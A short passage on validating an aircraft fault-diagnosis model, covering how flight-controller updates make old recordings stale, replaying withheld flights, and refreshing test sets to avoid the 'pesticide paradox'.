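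The flight controller determines how the motors respond to damage, and the Delft flights show how much that can matter. After a flight-control software update, old recordings no longer represent how the aircraft behaves. Such an update is easy to overlook because the diagnosis model itself hasn't changed.

If only the model has changed, the developer can run the new version on old withheld flights without flying again. The developer can also use service flights if the operator has kept the raw sensor data and the inspection results. The count still restarts from zero after every fix, but the developer can rebuild some of it by scoring the new version on these old cases. Recordings can't show the result of an action that the old version did not take. If the new version orders a landing that the old one did not, someone has to test that landing in a simulator or in the air.

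Old test flights also lose value with repeated use, a problem that *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* calls the pesticide paradox, after pests that survive a repeatedly used pesticide. The developer should therefore keep some newly labelled service cases out of each round of training and use them for testing, including faults that the model missed but the random inspections found.
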